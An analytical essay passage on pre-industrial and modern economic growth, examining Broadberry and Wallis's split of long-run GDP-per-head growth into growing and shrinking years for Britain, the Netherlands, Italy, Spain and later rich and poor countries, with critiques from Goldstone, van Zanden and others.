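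When the sources changed around 1720, fluctuations in measured GDP shrank by two thirds, while those in farm prices shrank by only about a sixth. Broadberry and colleagues concluded that the original series exaggerated the early GDP fluctuations. They rescaled the series so that the ratio of GDP fluctuations to price fluctuations is the same in every period. This reduces the GDP fluctuations of 1551–1720 to about 42 percent of their original size without changing the trend or the dates of peaks and troughs.

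The rescaled series is more believable, but it isn't independent evidence of how volatility differed between the four periods, because its volatility in each period is price volatility multiplied by a constant. The constant comes from 1721–1870, when farming was a smaller part of the economy. A failed harvest should have hurt GDP more in 1300 than in 1850, so the rescaling may have removed some real volatility along with the errors.

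Comparisons within a single source are more reliable. In the probate period, the average deviation fell from 2.66 percent in 1621–1670 to 2.14 percent in 1671–1720, so the economy probably did become less volatile in the late seventeenth century. The good data after 1720 show no further trend, with average deviations of 1.76 percent in 1721–1770, 2.06 percent in 1771–1820 and 1.79 percent in 1821–1870.

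### Clark's estimates from incomes

Economists can also estimate GDP from the income side, as the sum of wages, land rents and income from capital. Using this method, the economic historian Gregory Clark found that GDP per head stagnated in the long run. The output estimates by Broadberry and colleagues show growth of 0.20 percent a year between 1270 and 1700, enough to more than double income per head, and 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870. If both series end at about the same nineteenth-century level, Clark's implies that medieval people were far richer than the output estimates suggest.

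The two sides disagree about basic facts, including how much land English farmers plowed in 1300. Clark estimated that they plowed much more than in 1800, which Broadberry and colleagues consider unlikely. Other evidence, such as the possessions people left at death and the spread of new consumer goods, also points to modest growth before the Industrial Revolution.

A change in the working year could explain part of the disagreement. Most wage records give pay per day, but yearly income also depends on the number of days worked. According to Broadberry and colleagues, workers seem to have taken more time off in the fifteenth century, when wages were high, and to have worked harder from the sixteenth century on, as daily wages fell. An estimate that holds the working year constant will therefore overstate medieval income and miss some of the later growth. This is a good reason to prefer the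 output series for long-run growth. However, Bouscasse and colleagues used wage data to estimate productivity and found growth from about 1600, so wage data don't necessarily imply stagnation.

### Good and bad years from 1700 to 1870

Broadberry and Wallis published two sets of British figures, in 2017 and 2025. The two versions agree on 1750–1800 but differ greatly on 1700–1750:

| Period | Frequency of growing | Growing rate | Shrinking rate | Contribution of growing | Contribution of shrinking | Long-run growth |
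|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1750, 2017 version | 50% | 4.76% | −4.31% | 2.38 | −2.15 | 0.23% |
| 1700–1750, 2025 version | 52% | 2.85% | −2.78% | 1.48 | −1.33 | 0.15% |
| 1750–1800, both versions | 54% | 2.47% | −1.98% | 1.34 | −0.91 | 0.43% |
| 1800–1870, 2017 version | 61% | 3.00% | −2.73% | 1.85 | −1.05 | 0.79% |

The 2025 article cites an earlier version of the business-cycle study as a source for its British data, so the rescaling probably explains why the figures for 1700–1750 changed. Because the rescaling does not affect any year after 1720, the 2017 figures for 1800–1870 should still be comparable with the others.

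Between the first and second halves of the eighteenth century, the share of years with growth rose from 52 to 54 percent, or one extra year in fifty. The average growth rate in those years fell, so their contribution to long-run growth fell by 0.14 percentage points. The contribution of shrinking years improved by 0.42 points because contractions became much milder. Long-run growth therefore rose by 0.28 points, and Broadberry and Wallis conclude that growing years caused none of the improvement. Broadberry likewise describes the whole Industrial Revolution as less about faster growth than about avoiding decline.

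Between 1750–1800 and 1800–1870, the contribution of growing rose by 0.51 points, while the contribution of shrinking worsened by 0.14 points. The acceleration therefore came entirely from growing, the reverse of the eighteenth-century result.

In 2017, Broadberry and Wallis compared 1800–1870 directly with 1700–1750 and did not discuss this step. On the original figures, the contribution of growing fell from 2.38 to 1.85 between those two periods. With the revised figures for 1700–1750, it rises from 1.48 to 1.85, while the contribution of shrinking improves from −1.33 to −1.05. Growing then accounts for 57 percent of the acceleration. The revision removes about three quarters of the reduction in shrinking that they reported in 2017.

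The contributions combine frequencies and rates, so they don't show directly whether growth in good years became faster or good years became more common. In the table below, one element changes at a time while the other two keep their earlier-period values. The parts don't add up exactly to the total because the changes reinforce or offset one another.

| Effect on long-run growth, percentage points | 1700–1750 to 1750–1800 | 1750–1800 to 1800–1870 |
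|---|---|---|
| Frequency of growing | +0.11 | +0.31 |
| Growing rate | −0.20 | +0.29 |
| Shrinking rate | +0.38 | −0.35 |
| Actual change | +0.28 | +0.36 |

After 1800, the economy grew faster in good years and shrank more in bad ones, and the two changes roughly canceled out. The remaining change was that the economy grew in 61 percent of years, up from 54 percent, or about one extra good year in fourteen. Bad years may have been worse partly because the economy faced new kinds of shocks. Broadberry and colleagues find that weather and disease mattered less than before, while war, finance and interruptions to trade mattered more. In 1862, when the American Civil War cut off supplies of raw cotton, GDP was 7 percent below trend.

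The result is even clearer for total GDP, whose growth rose from 1.20 percent a year in 1750–1800 to 2.07 percent in 1800–1870. Years of growth added 1.78 percentage points to the average annual rate in the first period and 2.64 in the second, while years of shrinking subtracted 0.58 points in both periods. Over half of the acceleration came from faster population growth, which adds to output in both kinds of year.

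The economist Angus Maddison's separate estimates, which Broadberry and Wallis also use, lead to a similar conclusion. In the United Kingdom from 1820 to 1870, GDP per head rose in 73 percent of years, by an average of 2.72 percent in those years. Years of growth added 1.97 percentage points to the average annual growth rate, and years of decline subtracted 0.47. Both figures are better than Britain's in 1750–1800, and the larger contribution from years of growth accounts for about three fifths of the improvement. The comparison is loose because the territory and method differ, and because starting in 1820 leaves out two decades of weak growth.

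The faster growth of the late seventeenth century also came mostly from years in which GDP per head grew. GDP per head fell 0.31 percent a year in 1600–1650 and rose 1.07 percent a year in 1650–1700. In the original series, the contribution of growing years to this average rose from 2.96 to 4.05 percentage points, while that of shrinking years improved only from −3.27 to −2.98. The estimates for both periods rely mainly on the same kind of farm data, so the change of sources in 1720 can't explain much of the difference. But records from the Civil War and its aftermath are poor, and Broadberry and colleagues think the slump of 1659 looks worse in the data than it was.

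### Counts of fast years and long expansions

According to Broadberry and colleagues, total GDP grew by an average of more than 2 percent a year in every decade from the 1820s onward. Broadberry and Wallis counted runs of at least three consecutive years in which GDP per head rose, and found two in 1700–1750, four in 1750–1800 and six in the seventy years after 1800. They also found six in 1400–1450, when GDP per head did not grow in the long run.

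Growth was also frequent long before the Industrial Revolution. GDP per head rose in 58 percent of years between 1270 and 1348, more often than in either half of the eighteenth century. In the original series, it rose by an average of 4.29 percent in years of growth and fell by an average of 5.76 percent in years of decline, so long-run growth was only 0.04 percent a year. Many of the years of growth must have been recoveries from earlier falls. Broadberry and Wallis are right that growth of this kind does not raise income in the long run unless something limits the losses.

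### A calmer economy or less shrinking

Less shrinking can mean that something specifically prevented bad years. It can also mean that all fluctuations became smaller while average growth rose slightly. A simple model, which Broadberry and Wallis do not use, helps to separate the two. Suppose each year's growth is a random draw from a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

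contribution of growing = m × P + s × h

contribution of shrinking = m × (1 − P) − s × h

where P is the probability that GDP per head rises and h is the height of the standard bell curve at m/s. When m is small compared with s, as it is here, h is close to 0.4.

The term s × h appears in both lines with opposite signs. If fluctuations get smaller, both contributions move toward zero by nearly the same amount, and long-run growth stays at m. If m rises, both contributions improve. The following table sets m to the actual growth rate in each period and chooses s to fit the rest:

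| | 1700–1750, actual | Model: m = 0.15, s = 3.5 | 1750–1800, actual | Model: m = 0.43, s = 2.8 | 1800–1870, actual | Model: m = 0.79, s = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of growing | 52% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 61% | 59% |
| Growing rate | 2.85% | 2.85% | 2.47% | 2.40% | 3.00% | 3.10% |
| Shrinking rate | −2.78% | −2.74% | −1.98% | −2.08% | −2.73% | −2.52% |
| Contribution of growing | 1.48 | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.85 | 1.83 |
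| Contribution of shrinking | −1.33 | −1.32 | −0.91 | −0.92 | −1.05 | −1.04 |

The model fits closely. In it, the fall in s from 3.5 to 2.8 in the eighteenth century reduces both the gains from growing and the losses from shrinking by about 0.28 points. The rise in m then adds about 0.15 points to the gains and takes about 0.13 points off the losses. So roughly two thirds of the reduction in losses only offset smaller gains in good years and did not raise long-run growth.

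Broadberry and Wallis describe the decline in growth volatility in rich economies as asymmetric, with bad years improving by more than good years worsened. But a symmetrical distribution of annual growth rates produces the same pattern when its mean rises slightly, so the contributions of good and bad years to British growth are not evidence that the underlying distribution is asymmetric.

Broadberry and Wallis use the fall in the contribution of growing to reject a uniform upward shift from technological progress. Between the two halves of the eighteenth century, the fall does count against a shift on its own, although a shift combined with smaller fluctuations fits well. But the fitted value of s is the same for 1700–1750 and 1800–1870, and only the mean is higher in the later period, so the British data across these two periods look almost exactly like a uniform shift.

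The lower volatility of 1750–1800 may not be real. If each year is an independent draw, a difference as large as that between 3.5 and 2.8 would arise by chance about one time in eight. The estimate for 1700–1750 also includes two decades of probate data, and any error left after rescaling would make that period look more volatile than it was. Fluctuations could have stayed about the same size from 1700 to 1870 while the average growth rate rose.

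Business cycle lengths also support the idea of a shift. Broadberry and colleagues measured expansions and contractions relative to the trend, and found that both averaged about 1.6 years in 1500–1700 and about 1.7 years in 1700–1870. Growth was therefore below its trend in about half of all years before and after 1700. But total GDP fell in only 29 percent of years in 1800–1870, down from 52 percent in 1700–1750. Because the trend was rising faster, many downturns became years of slow growth instead of decline.

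Less shrinking could still have been an important cause. Anything that prevents the worst slumps both raises the average and reduces fluctuations. If bad years after 1750 had been a fifth milder and nothing else had changed, long-run growth would have risen from 0.15 to about 0.42 percent, almost exactly the actual figure. The contribution of growing would then have stayed at 1.48, whereas it actually fell to 1.34. But milder slumps leave less to recover from, so they might have weakened the good years. Fifty annual figures are too few to distinguish this explanation from a general improvement.

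As a rough estimate, the same model implies that GDP per head grew more than 5 percent in about four of the fifty years before 1750, two or three of the next fifty, and eight of the seventy after 1800. By this estimate, years of such fast growth were becoming rarer during the first acceleration.

### Farms, industry and services

If the Industrial Revolution changed the pattern of good and bad years, the change should appear in industry. Broadberry and Wallis compare each sector's output in 1270–1348 with its output in 1800–1870. Only in industry did growing contribute more and shrinking less. In agriculture both contributed less, and in services both contributed more. The share of years in which output fell dropped from 44 to 29 percent in industry and from 27 to 20 percent in services, but hardly changed in agriculture, going from 47 to 49 percent.

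The comparison spans more than five centuries, so it can't show when industry changed. The 2017 version has figures for the periods in between, and adding 1750–1800 makes the timing clearer:

| Contributions of growing and shrinking | 1270–1348 | 1750–1800 | 1800–1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 4.36 and −4.24 | 3.52 and −2.61 | 3.83 and −2.91 |
| Industry | 2.65 and −2.54 | 2.67 and −1.20 | 3.87 and −1.21 |
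| Services | 0.57 and −0.28 | 1.79 and −0.51 | 2.65 and −0.48 |

Industry's losses from shrinking had already halved by 1750–1800, but the contribution of growing was still the same as in the Middle Ages. After 1800 the contribution of growing rose by 1.2 points, while that of shrinking did not change. Services also improved after 1800, almost entirely through growing. In agriculture the gains and losses both rose, leaving its growth at 0.9 percent a year. The early figures come from the original series, so they probably overstate medieval fluctuations in both directions. This would exaggerate the fall in industry's losses from shrinking and hide some of the increase in its gains from growing.

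### Explanations for milder bad years

Broadberry and Wallis consider several explanations for the decline in shrinking, starting with the move out of agriculture. Harvests could easily fall 10 or 20 percent in a year, and agriculture's share of the economy fell from over 45 percent in 1381 to 22 percent in 1841. To test this explanation, they recalculated growth in 1270–1348 using the economy's 1841 structure, which raised it only from 0.16 to 0.18 percent a year. Using the medieval structure for 1800–1870 lowered growth from 2.07 to 1.74 percent. They conclude that changes within each sector mattered far more than the move out of agriculture.

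This test concerns long-run growth, but Broadberry and Wallis set out to explain shrinking, and the detailed figures in their 2017 version show that the economy's structure had a large effect on it. Weighted by each sector's share of the economy, the sectors' contributions of shrinking total −2.73 in 1270–1348 and −1.28 in 1800–1870. The change in sector shares alone accounts for between a third and a half of this reduction, depending on which period's sector behavior is held constant. With the sector behavior of 1270–1348, the new shares reduce the gains from growing by nearly as much as the losses from shrinking, so overall growth barely changes. With the sector behavior of 1800–1870, they reduce the gains by much less than the losses, and growth rises by a third of a point.

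A more varied economy also has fewer bad years because gains in one sector can offset losses in another. In 1800–1870, the contribution of shrinking for GDP as a whole was −0.58, less than half of the weighted total for the separate sectors. In 1270–1348 it was −2.37, only about an eighth smaller than the weighted total. These figures support Broadberry and colleagues' argument that diversification spread the risks. But this offsetting makes growth steadier, not faster, because each loss it removes cancels an equal gain.

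Besides their argument about a uniform shift, Broadberry and Wallis argue that technology contributed too little to faster growth to account for the decline in shrinking. They use older estimates by Crafts, in which output growth rose from 0.60 percent a year in 1760–1780 to 2.40 percent in 1831–1873, while TFP growth rose only from 0.05 to 0.35 percent, a sixth of the increase. But most of the increase in output growth came from more workers, capital and education. Growth in GDP per head, which is what needs explaining, rose by only 0.36 percentage points between 1750–1800 and 1800–1870, so an extra 0.3 points of TFP growth is large by comparison. Crafts's newer estimates of TFP growth after 1856 are much higher, which gives technology an even bigger role later in the period.

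Reduced population pressure on the land is easier to rule out as the reason income per head stopped falling back. England's population grew much faster after 1750, as births rose and deaths fell. When birth rates began to fall in the 1870s, economic growth slowed. Broadberry notes that GDP per head grew slightly faster after the Black Death and after the Civil War than in the first half of the nineteenth century. But the population was falling in both earlier periods, which left more land and capital for each person, and that could not continue indefinitely.

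Government policy cannot explain the early decline, because governments did not deliberately try to stabilize the economy through taxes and spending until the twentieth century. Even then, studies found that British budgets between 1945 and 1974 tended to worsen fluctuations. The Bank of England may have helped earlier. After a large London finance house collapsed in 1866, the Bank lent to others in difficulty, and the slump that followed was short. In 2017 Broadberry and Wallis also considered war as an explanation, but wars increase shrinking, and Britain fought many of them as its growth accelerated.

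Broadberry and Wallis regard institutions as the underlying cause. The 2017 version of their paper describes a possible mechanism. In many societies, the rules people face depend on who they are and which powerful group protects them. When power shifts, agreements that depended on the old order break down, trade shrinks and output falls. Where the same rules apply to everyone, business relationships can survive a change of rulers. This explanation is plausible, but for Britain they arrive at it largely by eliminating the alternatives, and they dismiss economic structure and technology too quickly. Their statistical evidence on political stability compares countries from 1875 onward, after British growth had already accelerated.

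## Holland, Italy and Spain: early growth that did or did not last

Several European economies grew quickly for decades before Britain industrialized. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) used annual estimates of GDP per head going back to the Middle Ages to reject the older view that Europe stagnated until the Industrial Revolution, but the growth they found did not last. The clearest cases are Italy and the Netherlands, where decades of fast growth did not lead to an industrial revolution. Such growth is therefore not enough to produce a sustained acceleration. Historians still dispute how much of the early growth survived and whether one spell built on another.

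### Italy and Spain after the Black Death

The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people within three years, and within a century the population had fallen by about half, leaving survivors with more land and capital each. Half-century averages from Broadberry and Wallis (2017) imply that Italy's GDP per head rose by about a fifth between 1348 and 1450. The population then began to recover, and by 1500 nearly all the gain was gone. By 1600 GDP per head was about 10 percent below its 1348 level.

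Italy grew very fast in some years during the rise. From 1400 to 1450, GDP per head grew by an average of 7.8 percent in the years when it increased. But it fell in 58 percent of years, by an average of 5.4 percent, and no expansion lasted three years. Over the half-century, growth averaged 0.08 percent a year.

In Spain, GDP per head fell 0.2 percent a year between 1348 and 1400. Broadberry and Wallis adopt an explanation by Álvarez-Nogal and Prados de la Escosura. Spain was thinly populated because Christian kingdoms were still settling land they had conquered from Muslim rulers. Land was already plentiful, so losing people did not make the survivors richer. The losses broke up trading networks and left people more isolated and less able to specialize. Some of Spain's later growth was recovery. GDP per head rose 0.34 percent a year between 1650 and 1700, recovering about two thirds of what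 it had lost in the previous fifty years.

### The Dutch Golden Age

Holland, the trading province around Amsterdam, is a better test because its boom did not depend on a falling population. Goldstone attributes it to improvements in shipbuilding, fishing, commercial farming and land drainage, and to the use of peat and wind for energy. Holland also took over much of the Baltic and North Atlantic trade after war ruined its rival Antwerp. Between the 1540s and the 1590s, the population grew 37 percent and GDP per head rose about 56 percent, or 0.9 percent a year, slightly faster than British GDP per head grew between 1800 and 1870.

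Total output kept growing until the 1640s, but after the 1590s the population grew at least as fast. By the 1670s GDP per head was 18.5 percent below its peak, and it did not return to its 1590s level until the 1760s. In 1800–1807 it was only 4.4 percent above that level.

During the boom, Holland's economy shifted rapidly toward services, which grew from 48 to 65 percent of output between the 1540s and the 1560s, while agriculture shrank from 21 to 14 percent. The structure of the economy then changed little for two centuries. Moving people into more productive work speeds up growth only until the move is complete. Much of the growth in the Golden Age may therefore have been a level effect.

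Dutch productivity also grew unusually fast between 1540 and 1620. Broadberry and Wallis estimate that total factor productivity (TFP) rose 0.64 percent a year in that period, compared with at most 0.35 percent in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain on the older estimates they use. Crafts's newer figures put British TFP growth above this Dutch rate only after 1856. After 1620, Dutch TFP fell sharply until 1665 and then barely grew, so it had no upward trend over 1540–1800.

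Growth of 0.64 percent a year raises TFP by two thirds over eighty years. To cancel that gain by 1665, TFP would have had to fall more than 1 percent a year for 45 years. Shipbuilders and drainage engineers are unlikely to have forgotten their techniques that quickly, but measured TFP also falls when trade declines and ships lie idle, or when further investment adds little output. GDP per head held up better than TFP, so the Dutch must have been using more capital, education or labor per person.

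At its low point in the 1670s, Holland's GDP per head was still about 27 percent higher than in the 1540s, so the province had kept about half of its gain. Goldstone argues that Holland was not exceptional in keeping its gains, because Italy's decline was about the same size as Holland's, with GDP per head 20 percent lower in 1570 than at its peak in 1450. But Italy's GDP per head had risen only about a fifth above its level before the plague, so a fall of 20 percent reversed all of that growth.

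### Long expansions and contractions

Broadberry and Wallis counted growing and shrinking episodes (at least three consecutive years of growth or decline) in four countries. The counts below are from 2017, before the British data were revised, but the 2025 article describes the same ranking. The last four columns average their half-century figures over the whole period.

| 1348–1870 | Growing episodes | Shrinking episodes | Frequency of growing | Contribution of growing | Contribution of shrinking | Long-run growth |
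|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 35 | 19 | 53% | 2.49 | −2.19 | 0.30% |
| Netherlands | 34 | 17 | 57% | 2.93 | −2.66 | 0.27% |
| Italy | 40 | 29 | 53% | 1.76 | −1.75 | 0.01% |
| Spain | 34 | 25 | 52% | 1.72 | −1.67 | 0.05% |

Italy had the most long expansions but grew the least. Broadberry and Wallis conclude that Britain and the Netherlands overtook Italy and Spain because they had fewer long contractions.

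In the table, however, Britain and the Netherlands lost more in shrinking years than Italy and Spain did, and came out ahead because they gained even more in growing years. But the table uses the original British figures, which exaggerate early fluctuations. As a rough estimate, applying Broadberry and colleagues' later rescaling changes Britain's contributions to about 1.7 from growing years and −1.4 from shrinking years. Britain's entire advantage over Italy then comes from less shrinking, as Broadberry and Wallis argue. This result depends on the rescaling, which is an uncertain correction for measurement error.

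The rescaling covers only Britain, and the Dutch figures look at least as noisy. Between 1600 and 1650, Dutch GDP per head supposedly rose 11.9 percent in the average growing year and fell 10.1 percent in the average shrinking year. Such errors also affect the number of episodes counted, because a false rise in the middle of a slump splits it into two parts that may each be too short to qualify.

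As a rough benchmark, if each year were an independent draw with the frequencies in the table, Italy would have had about 36 long expansions and 29 long contractions, very close to the actual numbers. The Netherlands would have had about 41 and 24. Both of its actual counts are seven lower, as one would expect if errors were breaking up the runs. Britain would have had about 37 and 28. It had almost that many long expansions but nine fewer long contractions, a gap about twice what chance would typically produce. The British figures are therefore the better evidence that northern economies avoided long slumps.

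Avoiding slumps was not enough either. Of the four countries, the Netherlands had the fewest periods of economic contraction and the most years of growth, yet Britain industrialized first. Broadberry describes a similar case in Japan, where GDP per head rose between 1450 and 1600, stayed level, and rose again in the eighteenth century, with no major decline. Japan started from a low income and grew slowly, and its modern growth began only after 1868.

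### Goldstone's efflorescences

In 2002 Goldstone introduced the term "efflorescence" for a burst of growth in a pre-industrial society. He wanted to show that stagnation and modern growth were not the only possible outcomes for such societies. In an efflorescence, several improvements in farming, energy, manufacturing or trade arrive close together and raise both population and income per head for a few decades. Once people have adopted the improvements everywhere they are useful, growth in income per head stops. Later population growth prevents further gains, although society often keeps the earlier ones. His examples include classical Athens, Song China and Renaissance Italy, and he calls the Dutch Golden Age a classic case.

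Goldstone applies the same idea to Britain before 1750. He calculates from Broadberry and colleagues' data that GDP per head rose 135 percent between 1270 and 1750, but would have risen only 12.4 percent without the growth in 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, two half-centuries when the population fell. He concludes that Britain had not yet shown that it could raise income per head substantially while its population grew.

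Broadberry replies that the two declines in population are hardly comparable. The population fell 1.32 percent a year after the Black Death but only 0.06 percent a year in the late seventeenth century, far too little to explain the growth of that period. Broadberry is right about the decline, but Goldstone also argues that the lack of population growth helped. He estimates that if the population had grown at its earlier rate of about 0.6 percent a year, the same increase in output would have left income per head almost unchanged. This estimate overstates the effect because it assumes that the extra people would have produced nothing.

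Goldstone and Broadberry also disagree about 1750–1800. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that farm output grew faster than the population, while three other sets of estimates show farm output per head falling by between 25 and 35 percent. Evidence on diets and heights also suggests that food became scarcer. Goldstone calculates that if farm output per head fell by 25 percent, British GDP per head grew by 0.20 percent a year rather than 0.39 percent. Broadberry answers that even 0.20 percent is remarkable when the population was growing by 0.77 percent a year. Even so, Goldstone's correction would remove most of Britain's acceleration in the second half of the eighteenth century and make the acceleration after 1800 more abrupt.

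Broadberry (2021), the published version of his reply, *Historical national accounting and dating the Great Divergence*, maintains that income per head in Britain and Holland had risen in steps since the mid-fourteenth century. Goldstone accepts that both countries kept their gains but denies that this was unusual or that it led to modern growth. Italian GDP per head was the same in 1750 as in 1500. It was about 40 percent higher than England's had been between 1400 and 1650, yet Italy did not grow further.

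### How one Dutch series supports two histories

Jan Luiten van Zanden, who helped produce the Dutch estimates, reads them very differently from Goldstone. In *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*, van Zanden and Bolt (2021) report that Holland's GDP per head grew at a stable rate of about 0.2 percent a year from 1348 to 1807, with no statistically significant breaks.

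They object to Goldstone's method of comparing selected decades. Individual observations are unreliable. In the series, GDP per head falls 15.6 percent in 1546 and rises 24.2 percent in 1547, from which they would conclude only that 1546 was a bad year and 1547 a much better one. Averaging over decades helps, but a historian looking for a cycle can still choose the peaks and troughs. A regression leaves less room for choice because it fits a line to every year in the series.

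Both descriptions can be correct because a short burst of growth can produce the same long-run average as steady growth. Goldstone's figures imply that GDP per head rose about 63 percent between the 1540s and 1800–1807, an average of 0.19 percent a year. That is almost exactly van Zanden and Bolt's trend, even though about nine tenths of the growth happened in the first fifty years.

A straight line can also suggest steady growth when the economy grew only once. If income per head is flat for 250 years, jumps 56 percent, and is flat for another 250, the best-fitting line through the logarithm of income rises about 0.13 percent a year. Van Zanden and Bolt did fit separate lines to shorter periods and found positive growth in all of them, but the growth rate for a shorter period depends on where the period starts and ends. In Broadberry and Wallis's figures, which use the same Dutch estimates,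 GDP per head fell 0.49 percent a year between 1650 and 1700.

Holland's GDP per head was only 4.4 percent higher in 1800–1807 than in the 1590s. Steady growth of 0.2 percent a year would have made it about 50 percent higher. Errors in the averages for two decades could hardly explain so large a gap. If the 1590s were far above the trend, the economy must have taken generations to return to it, which is not very different from Goldstone's long stagnation.

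One weakness of Goldstone's account is that it begins in 1510. Broadberry and Wallis's averages for the Netherlands are positive in every half-century from 1348 to 1600, and the overall average for that period is about 0.44 percent a year. The average for 1600–1800 is almost exactly zero. Although the evidence before 1500 is thinner, growth seems to have lasted two and a half centuries, much longer than the few decades of an efflorescence, before two centuries of stagnation.

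Van Zanden and Bolt also reject a stronger claim than Goldstone makes. They say his hypothesis requires long periods of falling income, but he expects income to stagnate at the new level. Even if income did not fall back to its starting point, it could still have grown in steps.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Better estimates of how long shocks last would help here, as they would for Britain. If typical shocks are 10 percent and fade within a year, a fifty-year growth rate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, and the Golden Age stands out clearly from a trend of 0.2 percent. If the shocks are permanent, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and even the Golden Age could be chance. Failing to find a significant break is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, unless the test could have detected one.

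Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero (2022), in *War, pandemics, and modern economic growth in Europe*, use the data to locate trend breaks in six countries. They divide each series into segments with separate straight trends, choosing the division that gives the smallest squared errors, and add another break only if the improvement is statistically significant. They find breaks at similar dates in nearly all six countries, often around plagues and wars, which counts against a single stable trend. But they find no phase of negative trend growth in Britain or the Netherlands, while the other countries often lost much of what they had gained.

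This supports Broadberry's distinction between economies that kept their gains and those that lost them. It doesn't settle whether Dutch growth was steady or came in steps. The researchers must set a minimum segment length, which they adjusted for each country. A short boom may therefore share a segment with the stagnation after it.

The contrast with Italy and Spain also depends on how historians constructed the data. The British and Dutch estimates add up the output of many industries. Those for Italy and Spain mostly infer GDP indirectly from wages, prices and the share of people living in towns, a method that can miss new products and industries. Van Zanden and Bolt compare the two methods for England between 1250 and 1820 and find that GDP per head grew by 50 percent using the indirect method and 150 percent using the output method.

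Over 570 years, that difference is about 0.09 percentage points a year. Adding it to Italy's long-run growth would raise the rate from 0.01 to 0.10 percent, still only a third of Britain's. The true correction is probably smaller, because England changed more than Italy did and an indirect method would miss more of England's growth. So the method alone probably does not explain Italy's near-stagnation, but Italy's reversal after 1450 may have been milder than it looks.

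Goldstone argues that early gains in income did not accumulate from one leading economy to the next. In the estimates he uses, income per person in Britain and the Netherlands in 1750 was within 15 percent of Italy's peak three centuries earlier. He suggests that pre-industrial societies faced a ceiling of roughly $1,800 per person a year in 1990 prices. Such a ceiling would fit Bouscasse and colleagues' model, in which scarce land eventually stops wages from rising even if productivity keeps growing.

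But the Italian series is calculated backward from a nineteenth-century income level, so if it understates growth, it overstates medieval income. Van Zanden and Bolt cite a separate comparison for 1427 that puts Tuscany much lower relative to England and Holland than the usual series do. If similar comparisons for other dates agree, Britain and Holland had passed Italy's peak before the Industrial Revolution, and Goldstone puts the ceiling in the wrong place.

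## Rich and poor countries since 1820

Annual estimates of GDP per head cover many more countries after 1820 than before, so long-run growth can be broken down into growing and shrinking years for economies that became rich and for many that did not. Less shrinking accounts for most of the improvement in Western countries. They now have little shrinking left to reduce, so this can add little to future growth. The fastest growth since 1950 was in countries that could copy others, and it came from much higher growth rates in their growing years.

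### Western countries before and after 1950

Broadberry and Wallis apply their identity to 14 European countries, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The averages are:

| | 1820–1870 | 1870–1910 | 1910–1950 | 1950–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of growing | 66% | 67% | 65% | 88% |
| Growing rate | 3.88% | 3.16% | 5.20% | 3.06% |
| Shrinking rate | −3.04% | −2.30% | −6.10% | −1.23% |
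| Contribution of growing | 2.47 | 2.10 | 3.33 | 2.72 |
| Contribution of shrinking | −1.08 | −0.79 | −2.09 | −0.16 |
| Long-run growth | 1.40% | 1.31% | 1.23% | 2.55% |

Long-run growth rose by 1.15 percentage points between 1820–1870 and 1950–2008. Broadberry and Wallis attribute 21 percent of the rise to years when economies grew and 79 percent to less shrinking. The 21 percent came from years of growth becoming more common, since growth in those years slowed.

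The split depends heavily on the starting period. Annual figures begin between 1820 and 1870 for the European countries and in 1870 for the other four, so the first column covers fewer countries than the last. If the comparison starts from 1870–1910 instead, growing and shrinking each account for about half of the rise.

The 79 percent is also weak evidence of how much preventing slumps achieved. The bell-curve model that fitted the British figures fits these too, with average growth of 1.40 percent and a standard deviation of 4.2 points in 1820–1870, and 2.55 percent and 2.3 points in 1950–2008. If the average had risen but fluctuations had stayed as large as before, growing would have accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. As in eighteenth-century Britain, smaller fluctuations increased the share of the improvement attributed to less shrinking, without necessarily increasing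 the total improvement.

Growth in good years was fastest between 1910 and 1950, when long-run growth was slowest. The two world wars and the Great Depression caused deep slumps, and much of the growth in good years must have been recovery from them. Fast years were common in the decades before growth rose in 1950, but they were a poor predictor of that rise.

It is also doubtful how much of the rise after 1950 was a sustained acceleration. *Institutions, Growth Accelerations and Growth Collapses* (Pritchett 2016) describes growth per head in the rich Western countries as amazingly constant at about 2 percent a year since the nineteenth century, apart from the Depression and the Second World War. Extending Denmark's trend from 1890 to 1901 for another 102 years predicts its GDP per head in 2003 to within 3 percent. Pritchett repeats the exercise for other rich countries, but admits to cheating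 a bit by choosing the best starting period for each.

Growth nearly doubled after 1950, but the averages in the table, weighted by the length of each period, come to about 1.8 percent a year for 1870–2008, which is close to a steady 2 percent. The fast decades after 1950 partly made up for the slow ones before. Pritchett also finds that many rich countries had only one break in their growth after 1950, usually a slowdown when the postwar boom ended.

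### Rich and poor countries since 1950

For 1950–2011, Broadberry and Wallis use the Penn World Table, a standard international dataset, and group 142 countries by income per head in 2000. The rates below are the contributions they report divided by the corresponding frequencies.

| | Richest countries (above $20,000) | Poorest countries (below $2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of growing | 84% | 63% |
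| Growing rate | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Shrinking rate | −2.3% | −4.4% |
| Contribution of growing | 3.19 | 2.48 |
| Contribution of shrinking | −0.37 | −1.63 |
| Long-run growth | 2.83% | 0.85% |

Years in which economies shrank account for 64 percent of the difference in long-run growth between the richest and poorest countries, and years in which they grew account for 36 percent. The poorest countries grew slightly faster than the richest in the years they grew, so growing contributed less to their long-run growth only because they grew less often. If they had grown as often as the richest countries, with the same rates of growing and shrinking as before, their long-run growth would have been about 2.6 percent a year, which would have closed almost nine tenths of the gap.

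Some of this pattern comes from how the countries are grouped. A country whose economy shrank often after 1950 was likely to be poor in 2000 as a result. Shrinking also does not become steadily rarer as income rises. When Broadberry and Wallis sort countries into eight equal groups by income, the frequency of shrinking is nearly flat from the third-poorest group to the second-richest, and only the richest group is clearly different.

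Broadberry and Wallis think political stability explains economic stability, and the broad contrast between Western countries and the rest supports this. Between 1875 and 2015, about 2 percent of governments in the 18 Western countries came to power irregularly, for example through a coup, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. But they acknowledge that as income rises through the middle income groups, political upheavals become less frequent while economic shrinking does not. Stable government may be necessary for a stable economy, but it does not seem to have been enough in those countries.

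### How much less shrinking could still add

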